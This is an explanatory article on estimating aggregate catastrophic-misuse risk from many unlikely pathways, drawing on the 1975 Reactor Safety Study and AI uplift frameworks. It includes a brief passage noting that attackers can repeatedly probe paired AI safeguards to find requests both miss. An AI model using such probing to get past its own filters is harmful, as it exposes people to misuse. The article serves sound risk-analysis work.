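# Estimating the total risk from many unlikely pathways to catastrophic misuse

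## How individually unlikely pathways add up

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm on a very large scale, such as a biological or chemical attack that kills thousands of people. No single pathway to it looks likely. An attacker would have to want to cause such harm, acquire the skill, make the weapon and use it successfully, and most people who tried would fail at some step. But there are many pathways, many people who might try them and many years in which they might try, so the total risk can be large even if each pathway, person and year adds only a little.

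Estimating the total risk calls for quantitative risk analysis. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this discipline to the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century. Researchers are now trying to adapt it to the help that AI systems might give an attacker. The basic unit of this analysis is the pathway, a sequence of steps that leads from a starting event to the catastrophe.

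### Three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the definition of risk that most later work starts from. Under this definition, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each set of answers makes one row of a table, with a scenario, a likelihood and an amount of damage, and the risk is the whole table.

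Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence, and preferred "probability and consequence". Suppose one pathway has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing a million. Both have an expected toll of one death a year, but few people would plan for them in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick therefore plotted their table of scenarios as a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Fixing one level, say 1,000 deaths, picks out a single point on the curve, and most of the arithmetic below calculates the probability at such a point.

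Critics can object that the real list of scenarios is endless and that the dangerous ones are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a row named "other" and estimating its likelihood like any other row's, using the one piece of evidence that is always available, which is that nothing in that row has happened yet. This at least gives people a number to debate. The method works less well when a new technology has only just made a scenario possible, because the years without an incident before then provide very little evidence of its current likelihood.

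### Steps multiply

A biological or chemical misuse pathway usually has five stages. Someone forms the intent, acquires the capability (knowledge, skill, money and a place to work), produces the weapon and releases it, and the release causes harm on the scale in question. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes common danger thresholds across AI companies, uses six stages, adapted partly from a five-stage scheme by OpenAI.

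Every stage of a pathway stops some people. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, but the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Many people therefore have the capability, but very few have the intent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the intent and got through production, but it bungled the release, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14.

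Analysts estimate the chance that an attempt causes mass casualties by multiplying the chances of success at each step. In an invented example, one in ten groups that begin an attempt acquires the capability, one in twenty of those produces a weapon, one in five of those manages to release it, and one in ten releases causes mass casualties. The product is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 attempts.

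Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the exact probability of a pathway if each one is conditional on the steps before it. The probability of release, for example, has to be the probability among groups that have already produced a weapon, rather than among all groups that ever started. Ignoring this condition can make the answer badly wrong, and usually too low, because the same skill helps at several stages.

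Suppose that one attacker in ten is skilled and has a 50% chance of success at each of two stages, while the rest have a 1% chance at each. The average success rate at each stage is 5.9%, and squaring that gives about 0.35%. The true chance of clearing both stages is about 2.5%, seven times higher, because most attackers who clear the first stage are skilled and have a 50% chance at the second. Anterola and colleagues correct for this in their biological model by setting separate probabilities for each class of attacker, but their cyberattack model omits the correction. Most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

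### Pathways and attempts add

When any one of several routes is enough, by contrast, each extra route raises the total. Analysts often draw both kinds of combination as fault trees, which work back from the catastrophe, or event trees, which work forward from a first event. Anterola and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack in which an intruder gets into a network either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If the first works with probability p and the second, independently, with probability q, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If p is 30% and q is 20%, that chance is 44%. Adding the two probabilities would give 50%, because it double-counts the cases in which both would work.

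If the pathways are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3) and so on, which is one minus the probability that none occurs. Adding the probabilities instead double-counts the cases where more than one pathway occurs, but this makes little difference when the probabilities are small. Ten pathways at 1 in 1,000 a year add up to 1%, and the exact answer is 0.996%. Ten pathways at 20% each add up to an impossible 200%, while the exact answer is 89%.

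For rare catastrophes, analysts can usually estimate the total risk by adding the probabilities of the individual pathways. If one pathway has a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and fifty others have a chance of 1 in 10,000 each, the fifty together carry as much risk as the first. Yet anyone who reviewed them individually would probably dismiss all fifty.

Overlap between pathways makes the sum less accurate. Kaplan and Garrick asked for scenario categories that do not overlap, so that no event falls into two of them. This is hard with attackers because a group that chooses one pathway is usually not pursuing another, so an analyst who assigns the same group to both will count it twice. Pathways can also share a cause that makes several of them succeed together, in which case catastrophes cluster in the same years. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then lower than the formula for independent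 pathways gives, and the chance of several is higher.

Repetition is the same sum with identical terms. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and there are n independent attempts, then the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the 1 in 10,000 of the example above, a hundred attempts give a 1% chance of catastrophe, a thousand give 9.5% and ten thousand give 63%. Years accumulate in the same way:

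| Chance in one year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 39% | 63% |

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made an argument of this form in a 2026 essay quoted by Transformer. He worried that a large number of malicious but otherwise average people might gain an easy way to kill millions, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it". The formula supports his conclusion in the limit, because for any fixed p above zero, the probability approaches certainty as n grows. How soon this happens depends entirely on p and n, and the risk over a century is very different with a thousand attempts than with ten thousand.

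### Rates, chance and ignorance

Attempts occur at an annual rate, which is the expected number of events in a year and, unlike a probability, can exceed one. If events occur independently at a steady rate r, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−r). For a rate of 0.01, that probability is 0.00995, almost the same as the rate, but for a rate of 2 it is 0.86. Rates are convenient because the expected numbers of events from different pathways add exactly, whether or not the pathways are independent.

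Nobody knows the true rate of a catastrophe that has never happened, and this ignorance is different from chance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can't say how the next toss will land, but someone who has just picked up a bent coin also doesn't know what share of 10,000 tosses would be heads. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the share that repeated trials would produce, even imaginary ones, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. They described uncertainty like that about the bent coin as a probability curve over the possible frequencies. This is usually called parameter uncertainty, and the technical adjective for it is "epistemic", as opposed to "aleatory" for chance.

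Evidence narrows the curve, though often only from one side. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives the example of a toxicity test in which a hundred mice receive a low dose and none falls ill. The result rules out a high rate of illness but can't be used to distinguish one very low rate from another. A century without a biological catastrophe is evidence of the same kind. It would be extremely unlikely if the annual chance of catastrophe were 10%. It would be unsurprising if the chance were 1 in 1,000, since a century would then pass without a catastrophe about nine times in ten, and just as unsurprising if the chance were 1 in 1,000,000.

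Parameter uncertainty also changes how risk accumulates over time. If an analyst thinks a pathway is equally likely to be impossible or to have a 2% chance of occurring every year, the probability for the first year is 1%. Over a century it is 43%, rather than the 63% that the table above gives for 1% a year. The table treats the years as independent, but here they all depend on whether the pathway is possible, and there is a 50% chance that it isn't.

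An uncertain rate can have several "best estimates", each suited to a different question. For example, an analyst might give 60% credence to an annual rate of 1 in 100,000, 30% to 1 in 1,000 and 10% to 1 in 100.

The median is 1 in 100,000, the rate that comes closest to an even chance of being too high or too low. The mean, about 1 in 770, is the figure to use for betting on next year or weighing the cost of a precaution, since, as Kaplan and Garrick pointed out, the expected frequency is the probability. Three quarters of the mean comes from the 10% credence in the worst case. The 95th percentile is 1 in 100, which a cautious regulator can use as an upper bound on how bad the true rate could be without much surprising the analyst.

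These three figures describe one person's beliefs, yet they span a factor of a thousand. Readers learn very little from a report that quotes one without saying which it is. Means can be added across pathways, but medians and upper bounds generally cannot, so analysts often use simulation to estimate the uncertainty in the total.

### What AI changes

The risk that AI adds, called the uplift, is the difference between the risk with the AI assistance under study and the baseline risk without it. (Writers also use "uplift" for the increase in a single attacker's chance of success.) For each pathway, Anterola and colleagues multiply the yearly number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success. They do this once with AI and once without, then add up the differences across pathways.

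*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides AI's effect on catastrophic terrorism into three factors that AI can change: attempt rate, success rate and severity. The paper's conclusions are more confident for success rates than for the other two, but it notes that the increases compound. If each factor rises by half, expected harm more than triples.

Compounding is limited, however, because help at one stage multiplies the overall probability only by the improvement at that stage. In the example of 1 in 10,000, an AI system that made capability certain for everybody would raise the odds tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. Any further increase would require making production or release easier too. If the baseline was tiny, the risk can still be small after a tenfold increase. Jackson and colleagues warn that the baseline is becoming harder to observe because attackers, like everyone else, are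 starting to use AI routinely.

Events in 2026 made these estimates urgent. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and determined that both meet its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's 2025 safety framework sets that threshold at meaningful help that enables novices to create known threats. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment by a biosecurity non-profit, found Astra highly capable in biology but not a distinct step up from earlier models.

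The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Sella Nevo, who directs the AI security centre at the research organisation RAND, says in the same article that it is uncertain how fast biological AI will progress and who will first try to misuse it.

None of this yet gives a probability, because a capability is, in Jackson and colleagues' terms, a source of risk, and it leads to harm only through people, targets and circumstances. Most existing tests measure the early stages, where the obstacle is information, and no agreed tests measure what AI contributes to the later, physical stages. Anterola and colleagues wrote out the full product for a biological attack but assigned no values to the number of attempts or the harm, because they judged the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold.

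## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975: fault trees and event trees

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem half a century ago, when they had to estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for Congress that a severe accident at a nuclear power plant could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on the likelihood of such an accident and settled on about 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

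The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, replaced that guess with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60 people. The work took three years and cost about $4 million. The team had no meltdowns to count, because American commercial reactors of the kind they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without one.

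The record of 200 reactor-years without a core melt ruled out only very high rates, as does a century without a biological catastrophe. If the rate had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, there would still have been an 82% chance of no melt in that time. Pumps, valves and generators, however, fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. Rasmussen's team set out to calculate the probability of the rare accident from the probabilities of these common failures.

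### Event trees

The team analysed two plants as examples of the two main American designs: Surry, a pressurised water reactor, and Peach Bottom, a boiling water reactor. They began by listing initiating events, the first failures that could lead to a large release of radioactivity. The list was manageable because a large release can happen only if the fuel melts.

Fuel can melt in two main ways. In a loss-of-coolant accident, the plant loses its cooling water through a broken pipe. In the other, an event called a transient forces the reactor to shut down, and the systems that should remove the remaining heat then fail. Each reactor had about ten transients a year, nearly all of them harmless.

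For each type of initiating event, the team drew an event tree, which branches at every safety system that could change the outcome. After a large pipe break, the outcome depends on electric power, emergency cooling, the systems that remove radioactivity from the air, and the containment building around the reactor. Each of the four can work or fail, which makes 16 combinations. Only seven are possible, because none of the other systems works without power, and if emergency cooling fails, the molten core will eventually breach the containment.

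Each remaining branch is a pathway, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. One of the most important pathways at Surry began with the loss of power from the grid, which happened about once every five years. The backup pumps that carry heat away would then fail with probability 0.00015. If they did, the operators would have about an hour to restore grid power, and would fail to do so one time in five. The product is 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006, or 6 in a million reactor-years.

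The middle number applies only when the grid is down. With grid power, the backup pumps failed with probability 0.00004, just over a quarter as often. Some of the pumps ran on electricity, and without the grid they depended on emergency diesel generators. Surry's two reactors shared one of those generators.

The event trees for the pressurised water reactor contained about 130,000 conceivable sequences. The team discarded those that were physically impossible and those that were much less likely than others with the same outcome. About 1,000 sequences that ended in a core melt remained, and a few of them accounted for most of the probability of each size of release.

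### Fault trees and the two pumps

Event trees need a failure probability for every safety system, but most of these systems had failed as a whole too rarely to provide an estimate. The team therefore drew fault trees, which start from a system's failure and trace it back to its possible causes. In the study's simplified example, the safety systems lose power if either their alternating current or their direct current fails. An OR gate joins the two failures, and their probabilities approximately add. If each has a probability of 0.001, the probability of losing power is about 0.002.

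The alternating current fails only if the grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so an AND gate joins those two failures. If the failures are independent, analysts multiply the two probabilities. They continue down the tree until every branch ends in a kind of failure that has a past record, such as a pump not starting or an operator opening the wrong valve.

A fault tree can be rewritten as a list of minimal cut sets. Each is a set of events that together cause the failure at the top of the tree, but would not if any one of them were removed. Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which can supply enough water, and both send it through the same valve. Each pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the valve sticks shut once in every 100,000. The minimal cut sets are the valve alone and the two pumps together. If the pumps fail independently,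 both fail once in a million times, so the valve is ten times as likely as the pair of pumps to cause the system to fail.

Now suppose that 10% of each pump's failures have a common cause that disables both, such as a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. This happens once in 10,000 demands and adds another cut set:

| Minimal cut set | Failures per million demands, independent pumps | Failures per million demands, 10% common cause |
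|---|---|---|
| Valve sticks shut | 10 | 10 |
| Both pumps fail separately | 1 | 0.8 |
| One cause disables both pumps | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 11 | about 111 |

The pumps now fail together about once in ten thousand demands, a hundred times as often as before. A third pump would hardly help if the common cause disabled it too. All three would still fail together about once in ten thousand demands, compared with once in a billion if they failed independently.

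Rasmussen's team called these "common mode failures" and considered them the most uncertain part of the work. Earlier reliability calculations had often given failure probabilities too small to believe, and the team put much of its effort into finding dependencies that could cause such errors. They found, for example, that a large pipe break could send fragments of a pump's flywheel into the emergency cooling system meant to deal with the break. They also found that human error, testing and maintenance often contributed more to a system's failure probability than faulty hardware.

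### Failure data and uncertainty

Nuclear plants had only a few hundred reactor-years of operating experience, too little to estimate failure rates for most components, so the team also used data from fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants, where similar pumps and valves operate under similar conditions. For components that would face radiation or hot steam during an accident, specialists raised the failure rates and widened the uncertainty ranges. The resulting ranges usually spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and in a few cases a factor of 1,000.

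The team gave each uncertain failure rate a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed. The true rate is then as likely to be more than three times the median as less than a third of it. They used Monte Carlo simulation to find the uncertainty in a whole system's failure probability. A computer repeatedly drew a random value for every component and calculated the system's failure probability from those values. The spread of the results gave the uncertainty.

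Some evidence supported these calculations. For the two systems with enough operating history to check, the predicted and observed failure rates agreed to within about a factor of two. A British reliability group using similar methods had found that its predictions for some 50 system elements agreed with experience to within a factor of four. These checks support the estimates for single systems, but they provide much less support for the estimated probability of a core melt, whose accuracy also depends on whether the team found the important sequences and the dependencies between systems.

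### Adding up the sequences

The last step was to add up the accident sequences. For the pressurised water reactor, the main contributions in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study were as follows (the figure for transients is the sum of two that the study lists separately):

| Initiating event | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Small break in the cooling system (½ to 2 inches) | 20 |
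| Transients, mainly loss of grid power | 9 |
| Medium break (2 to 6 inches) | 6 |
| Failure of the valves between the high- and low-pressure systems | 4 |
| Large break (over 6 inches) | 3 |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 0.1 |

Small breaks contributed more than large ones mostly because they were ten times as common. The rows add up to about 42 in a million. The study's headline figure, an average for the two designs, was about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors the team expected by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt somewhere in the United States each year. Simple addition can give lower totals than the study's partly because the figures for single sequences are medians, and the median of a sum of very uncertain quantities is often higher than the sum of their medians.

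The study gave narrow uncertainty ranges. The error band was about a factor of three for the small-break figure and about a factor of ten for the medium-break figure. The study put the uncertainty in the probabilities on its curves of deaths and damage at a factor of five in either direction. Applying that factor to the core-melt estimate would give a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

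The valve failure was not the most likely cause of a core melt, making up only about a tenth of the total probability, but it accounted for most of the risk of the largest releases because it let radioactivity bypass the containment. The team calculated that testing the valves every month would make this failure about 20 times less likely. They had therefore found a cheap precaution whose value didn't depend on an exact estimate of the total.

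The team estimated that most core melts would kill nobody in the short term. They put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at 1 in 100,000,000 per plant per year. For 100 plants this came to 1 in 1,000,000 per year, the same probability the executive summary gave for a meteorite killing that many Americans.

The team had dismissed large electrical fires on qualitative grounds, partly because design rules required plants to keep the cables of different safety systems apart. Then, in March 1975, a fire burned cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team estimated from this one event that fires would add about 20% to the chance of a core melt, and concluded that this fell within the existing uncertainty. That was reasonable for the total, but they had omitted a pathway larger than several of those in the table.

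### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

In 1978 an outside committee chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Commission. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) accepted the method but not the stated precision. According to a summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the committee could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the error bounds were in general greatly understated. The committee also complained that the study was so hard to follow that it severely hindered many attempts to review it. Lewis said in a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the committee had commended the methodology and had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had either overstated or understated the risk.

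Widening the error bounds on a lognormal estimate raises the mean, even if the median stays the same. If the core-melt rate has a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 in 20,000 and a 90% range of a factor of five either way, the mean is about 1 in 12,000. If the range is a factor of fifty either way, the mean is about 1 in 1,200. Someone who accepts the median but widens the range that much should therefore weigh precautions as if the risk were ten times higher.

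Some of the study's defenders thought its estimates were too high rather than too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the Lewis review with one by the electricity industry's research institute, and concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. Science Applications had worked on the original study, so it was not neutral, but even it found that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

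The criticism led the Commission to reject part of the study, according to the American Nuclear Society. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it did not abandon the method.

Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a transient and became a small loss of coolant when a relief valve stuck open, and the operators made it worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. The study had singled out small leaks and human error as important. The accident released little radioactivity, as the study had predicted for most core melts.

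A single accident gives much less information about the rate. About 50 reactors operating for four more years brought the study's 200 reactor-years to roughly 400 by the time of the accident. The chance of at least one melt in that time was 2% at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and nearly 10% at 1 in 4,000, the top of the factor-of-five range. The accident therefore favours the higher rate by almost five to one, which is a good reason to raise the estimate but doesn't show that 1 in 20,000 was wrong.

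Near misses provide more evidence than meltdowns because there are more of them. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes how analysts for the Commission screened 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 52 significant precursors to core damage. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. Analysts still need a model to estimate how likely each incident was to end in a meltdown.

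Common causes also make it hard to decide how many accidents have happened since the study. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power supplies at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Counting the meltdowns as three independent accidents gives a much higher accident rate than counting them as one. Rasmussen's team had expected floods and tidal waves to add little to the risk at American plants.

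The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later updated and extended the 1975 study in NUREG-1150. The Commission still uses the study's method, probabilistic risk assessment, and now gives it a major role in regulation, alongside engineering judgement.

### What misuse lacks

Rasmussen's team could work without a record of meltdowns because they had the plans of both plants and knew that every large release had to pass through one physical event, the melting of the fuel. An analyst of misuse has no such plans and no single event that every pathway must pass through, and so can be much less confident that the list of pathways is complete. AI adds to the difficulty because, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, AI models, unlike power plants, are not built from parts that engineers understand individually. Jackson and colleagues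 similarly note that the classical methods assume analysts can specify in advance most of the ways a system can fail.

Although no core had melted, the team also had data on the component failures that could lead to a meltdown. Pumps, for example, had failed many times in many industries, and the team could compare some of its predictions with experience. For misuse, the events that could lead to catastrophe, such as a group acquiring the capability or managing a release, are themselves rare. Analysts mostly have to estimate their probabilities by judgement, and can't take them from other industries' records.

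The most important difference between a reactor accident and misuse is that misuse is intentional. In an accident, nobody times a pump's failure for when its backup is under repair, and testing one valve every month doesn't make another more likely to fail. Attackers can look for the weakest point and may change their plans when a route closes. Analysts of bioterrorism later tried to model this behavior. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of their total because, they wrote, "no convincing way could be found" to estimate its probability.

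The calculation for the two pumps also changes when there is an attacker. Suppose an AI developer has two safeguards, each of which misses one harmful request in 1,000. If their failures were independent, one harmful request in a million would get past both, and if 10% of their failures were shared, about one in 10,000 would. But these rates apply to requests that arrive at random. An attacker who can keep trying will search for requests that both safeguards miss, and can reuse any he finds.

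## A constructed model of twenty pathways: how uncertainty reaches the total

A rate estimated by judgement can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a small model shows how errors of that size affect a total. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of real risks.

The model has twenty pathways to a catastrophe. For each one, the analyst's median annual rate is 0.01%, and the 95th percentile is ten times the median, at 0.1%. The analyst gives every rate a lognormal distribution, as Rasmussen's team did for pumps and valves, so the 5th percentile is a tenth of the median, at 0.001%. The pathways don't overlap, so their rates add.

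### From twenty medians to one mean

The twenty medians add up to 0.2% a year. This is less than half of the expected rate because underestimates change the total more than overestimates do. Correcting a rate that is ten times too low in the analyst's table adds 0.09 percentage points to the total, while correcting one that is ten times too high removes only 0.009.

The size of the gap depends on σ, the standard deviation of the rate's natural logarithm. The 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is e^(1.645σ) times its median, a ratio that engineers call the error factor. Here it is 10, so σ is ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.40. The mean then follows:

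mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 0.01% × 2.66 ≈ 0.027%

Means add, so the expected total is twenty times this, about 0.53% a year or 1 in 190.

As with the core-melt rate, wider ranges raise the mean. The expected total would be 0.25% with an error factor of 3 and 1.7% with an error factor of 30.

A sceptic can fairly object that this calculation raises the risk estimate merely because the analyst is uncertain. About 40% of each pathway's mean comes from the 5% of cases in which its rate is above 0.1%, and the analyst seldom has evidence about the shape of the distribution in that range. The lognormal curve puts a 1% chance on a rate above 0.26%. If the analyst thinks a rate that high is impossible, the curve is wrong and the mean should come down, but otherwise the higher mean is the right one to use.

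### Independent and shared errors

The expected total is 0.53% however the errors are related, but the uncertainty around it is not. Suppose first that the errors are independent, so that learning one pathway's true rate would tell the analyst nothing about the others. Some rates will be higher than the analyst thinks and others lower, and the errors will partly cancel. Each rate has a standard deviation of about 0.066%. For independent quantities the variances add, which gives:

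standard deviation of the total = √20 × 0.066% ≈ 0.29%

The total's mean is twenty times that of a single pathway, but its standard deviation is only about four and a half times as large. A sum of lognormal quantities has no simple exact distribution, but a lognormal with the same mean and variance is a good approximation here. It gives a median of 0.47% and a 90% credible interval of about 0.2% to 1.1%, though the exact interval is slightly narrower. The sum of the medians, 0.2%, is at the bottom of this range.

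Now suppose that a single unknown drives all twenty rates. If one of them is five times its median, they all are. The total is then twenty times a single rate, and nothing cancels:

standard deviation of the total = 20 × 0.066% ≈ 1.3%

The median is 0.2% and the 90% interval runs from 0.02% to 2%. A mixed case, in which half the variance of each logarithm comes from a shared unknown and half is particular to the pathway, is much closer to the fully shared case than to the independent one:

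| Errors in the twenty rates | Mean total per year | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.53% | 0.47% | 0.2% to 1.1% |
| Half shared | 0.53% | 0.31% | 0.06% to 1.7% |
| Fully shared | 0.53% | 0.20% | 0.02% to 2% |

The difference between these rows matters most for an upper bound. The chance that the true rate exceeds 2% a year is 5% if the errors are fully shared and under 1% if they are independent.

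Assuming that the errors are independent makes the total look better known than it is. Each pathway's interval still spans a factor of a hundred, but the total's interval spans a factor of only five or six. This extra precision comes from the assumption alone, and an analyst could get as much of it as they wanted by dividing the pathways more finely. Splitting each pathway into ten variants, each with a tenth of the rate and its own independent error, would shrink the total's interval to about 0.4% to 0.7% without any new evidence.

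For misuse, many of the largest unknowns are shared across pathways. Nobody knows how many people want to cause mass casualties or how much practical skill a novice can gain from an AI system, and a wrong estimate of either would shift the rates of most pathways in the same direction. If the same few experts supply all the rates, their shared biases will have the same effect. Other unknowns affect only one pathway, such as how difficult production is on that pathway. A few push rates in opposite directions. For example, if the number of attackers is fixed, a larger share on one pathway leaves fewer for the rest, so the total is less uncertain than it would be if the rates were independent.

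One remedy is to include the shared unknown in the model. Jackson and colleagues describe Bayesian networks, in which each variable's probability depends explicitly on the variables that influence it. An analyst could make the number of willing attackers one such variable and let it influence all twenty rates. Someone would then have to estimate how strongly each rate depends on it, and Jackson and colleagues point out that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated numbers for these networks. Even a rough estimate is usually better than leaving the dependence out, which assumes it is zero.

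### Two steps with the same unknown

Within a single pathway, shared uncertainty changes the mean as well as the range. Suppose a pathway has two steps, and the probability of success at each has a median of 0.1% and a 95th percentile of 1%. Each probability then has a mean of about 0.27%. If the two uncertainties are independent, the mean probability of succeeding at both steps is the product of the means, about 7 in a million.

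If one unknown governs both steps, the two probabilities are high together or low together. The analyst has to average the square of the probability, and the average of a square is larger than the square of the average. For n steps that share one lognormal uncertainty, Song and Kim (2023), in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, give the ratio between the correct mean and the product of the means:

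ratio = e^(n(n − 1)σ²/2)

For two steps with an error factor of 10, this ratio is e^(1.96), or about 7, so the mean probability of passing both steps is about 50 in a million. If the correlation between the two logarithms is 0.5 instead of 1, the ratio falls to 2.7. For three fully correlated steps, the formula gives more than 350, but this is partly an artifact of the lognormal distribution, which allows "probabilities" above one. With the medians used here, these impossible values contribute nearly a quarter of the three-step mean.

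Engineers call this effect state-of-knowledge correlation. Apostolakis and Kaplan introduced it in 1981, according to *A Sensitivity Analysis of Interfacing Systems LOCA Frequency* (Kim, Park and Jang, 2014). For example, an analyst may estimate the failure rates of two pumps from the same data, so if one estimate is too low, the other is too. The pumps themselves can still fail independently, unlike in the common-cause failures that worried Rasmussen's team, where one event, such as a mechanic's mistake, disables both. As with the skilled and unskilled attackers, the few cases in which both probabilities are high account for most of the mean.

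Kim and colleagues found an example in South Korea's standard nuclear plants, where they studied a failure of the valves between the high- and low-pressure systems. The same type of accident had accounted for most of the risk of the largest releases at Surry. The main pathway required two identical motor-operated valves to rupture, and the analysts had assumed an error factor of 50 for the rupture rate. Treating the two uncertainties as independent gave about 1.8 accidents per billion years, while treating them as one uncertainty gave about 500, 286 times as many.

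That factor depends heavily on the assumed distribution. When Kim and colleagues used a newer data source, which describes the rupture rate with a gamma distribution (a curve with a thinner upper tail), the correlation raised the accident rate by a factor of only 4.3. The newer data also lowered the uncorrelated estimate by a factor of about 1,400. The correlation was a serious omission, but the choice of data had a larger effect on the estimate.

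In most reactor models the effect on the total is small. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the electricity industry's research institute, reports that it raised the core-damage rate by less than 10% in several sample models. Most accident sequences don't depend on two components with the same uncertain failure rate, and where they do, analysts have often already added a larger allowance for common-cause failures. However, the guide calculates that for pairs of components with an error factor of 10, the effect stays below 10% only if the sequences containing them make up less than about 2% of the total risk.

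A misuse model is unlikely to meet that condition. Each pathway has several steps, and their probabilities often come from the same experts or the same tests of an AI system, so nearly all of the total can depend on steps that share an uncertainty. If the experts have underestimated how much AI helps at one step, they have probably underestimated it at the next, so multiplying their average estimates will give too low an answer.

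### Years with the same unknown rate

Across many years, ignoring a shared uncertainty has the opposite effect and makes the chance of at least one catastrophe too high, as it did for the pathway that might have been impossible. Suppose the annual risk is either 0.1% or 10%, with equal odds. The average is 5.05%, and an analyst who applied it to each of 50 years would calculate:

1 − (1 − 0.0505)^50 ≈ 93%

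But no version of the world in this example has a risk of 5.05%. If the annual risk is 0.1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is 4.9%. If it is 10%, the chance is 99.5%. The correct answer is the average of these two:

½ × 4.9% + ½ × 99.5% ≈ 52%

Both calculations give an expected total of about 2.5 catastrophes. When the two cases are kept separate, almost all of these catastrophes happen in the high-risk case, which would have about five, while the low-risk case would very probably have none. Averaging the rate first spreads the same expected total over both cases, which overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe. The same mistake can occur when counting attackers instead of years, if a thousand attempts all depend on one unknown probability of success.

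Because the rate is uncertain, each year without a catastrophe also gives evidence about it. After ten such years, the analyst's credence in the 10% risk should fall from one half to about 26%, and the probability of a catastrophe in the next year from 5.05% to 2.7%. This calculation holds only if no new technology has changed the rate in the meantime.

In the model of twenty pathways, the probability of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is about 23% if the errors are independent and 17% if they are fully shared. Shared errors lower this long-run probability but raise the upper bound on the annual rate, so the more cautious assumption depends on which quantity the decision depends on. The same effects appear in real estimates, including the 2025 model of lone attackers from the research organisation GovAI.

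### Simulating the total

Formulas like these exist only for simple models. In *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*, Kaplan (1981) proposed a general rule of replacing every uncertain number with a probability distribution and every operation on numbers with the matching operation on distributions. He represented each distribution by a limited number of values. Most analysts now use Monte Carlo simulation, as Rasmussen's team did, because it is easier to apply to a large model.

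Each round of the simulation produces one total for the twenty pathways. The average of these totals over perhaps 100,000 rounds estimates the mean, and the values that cut off the lowest and highest 5% form the 90% interval.

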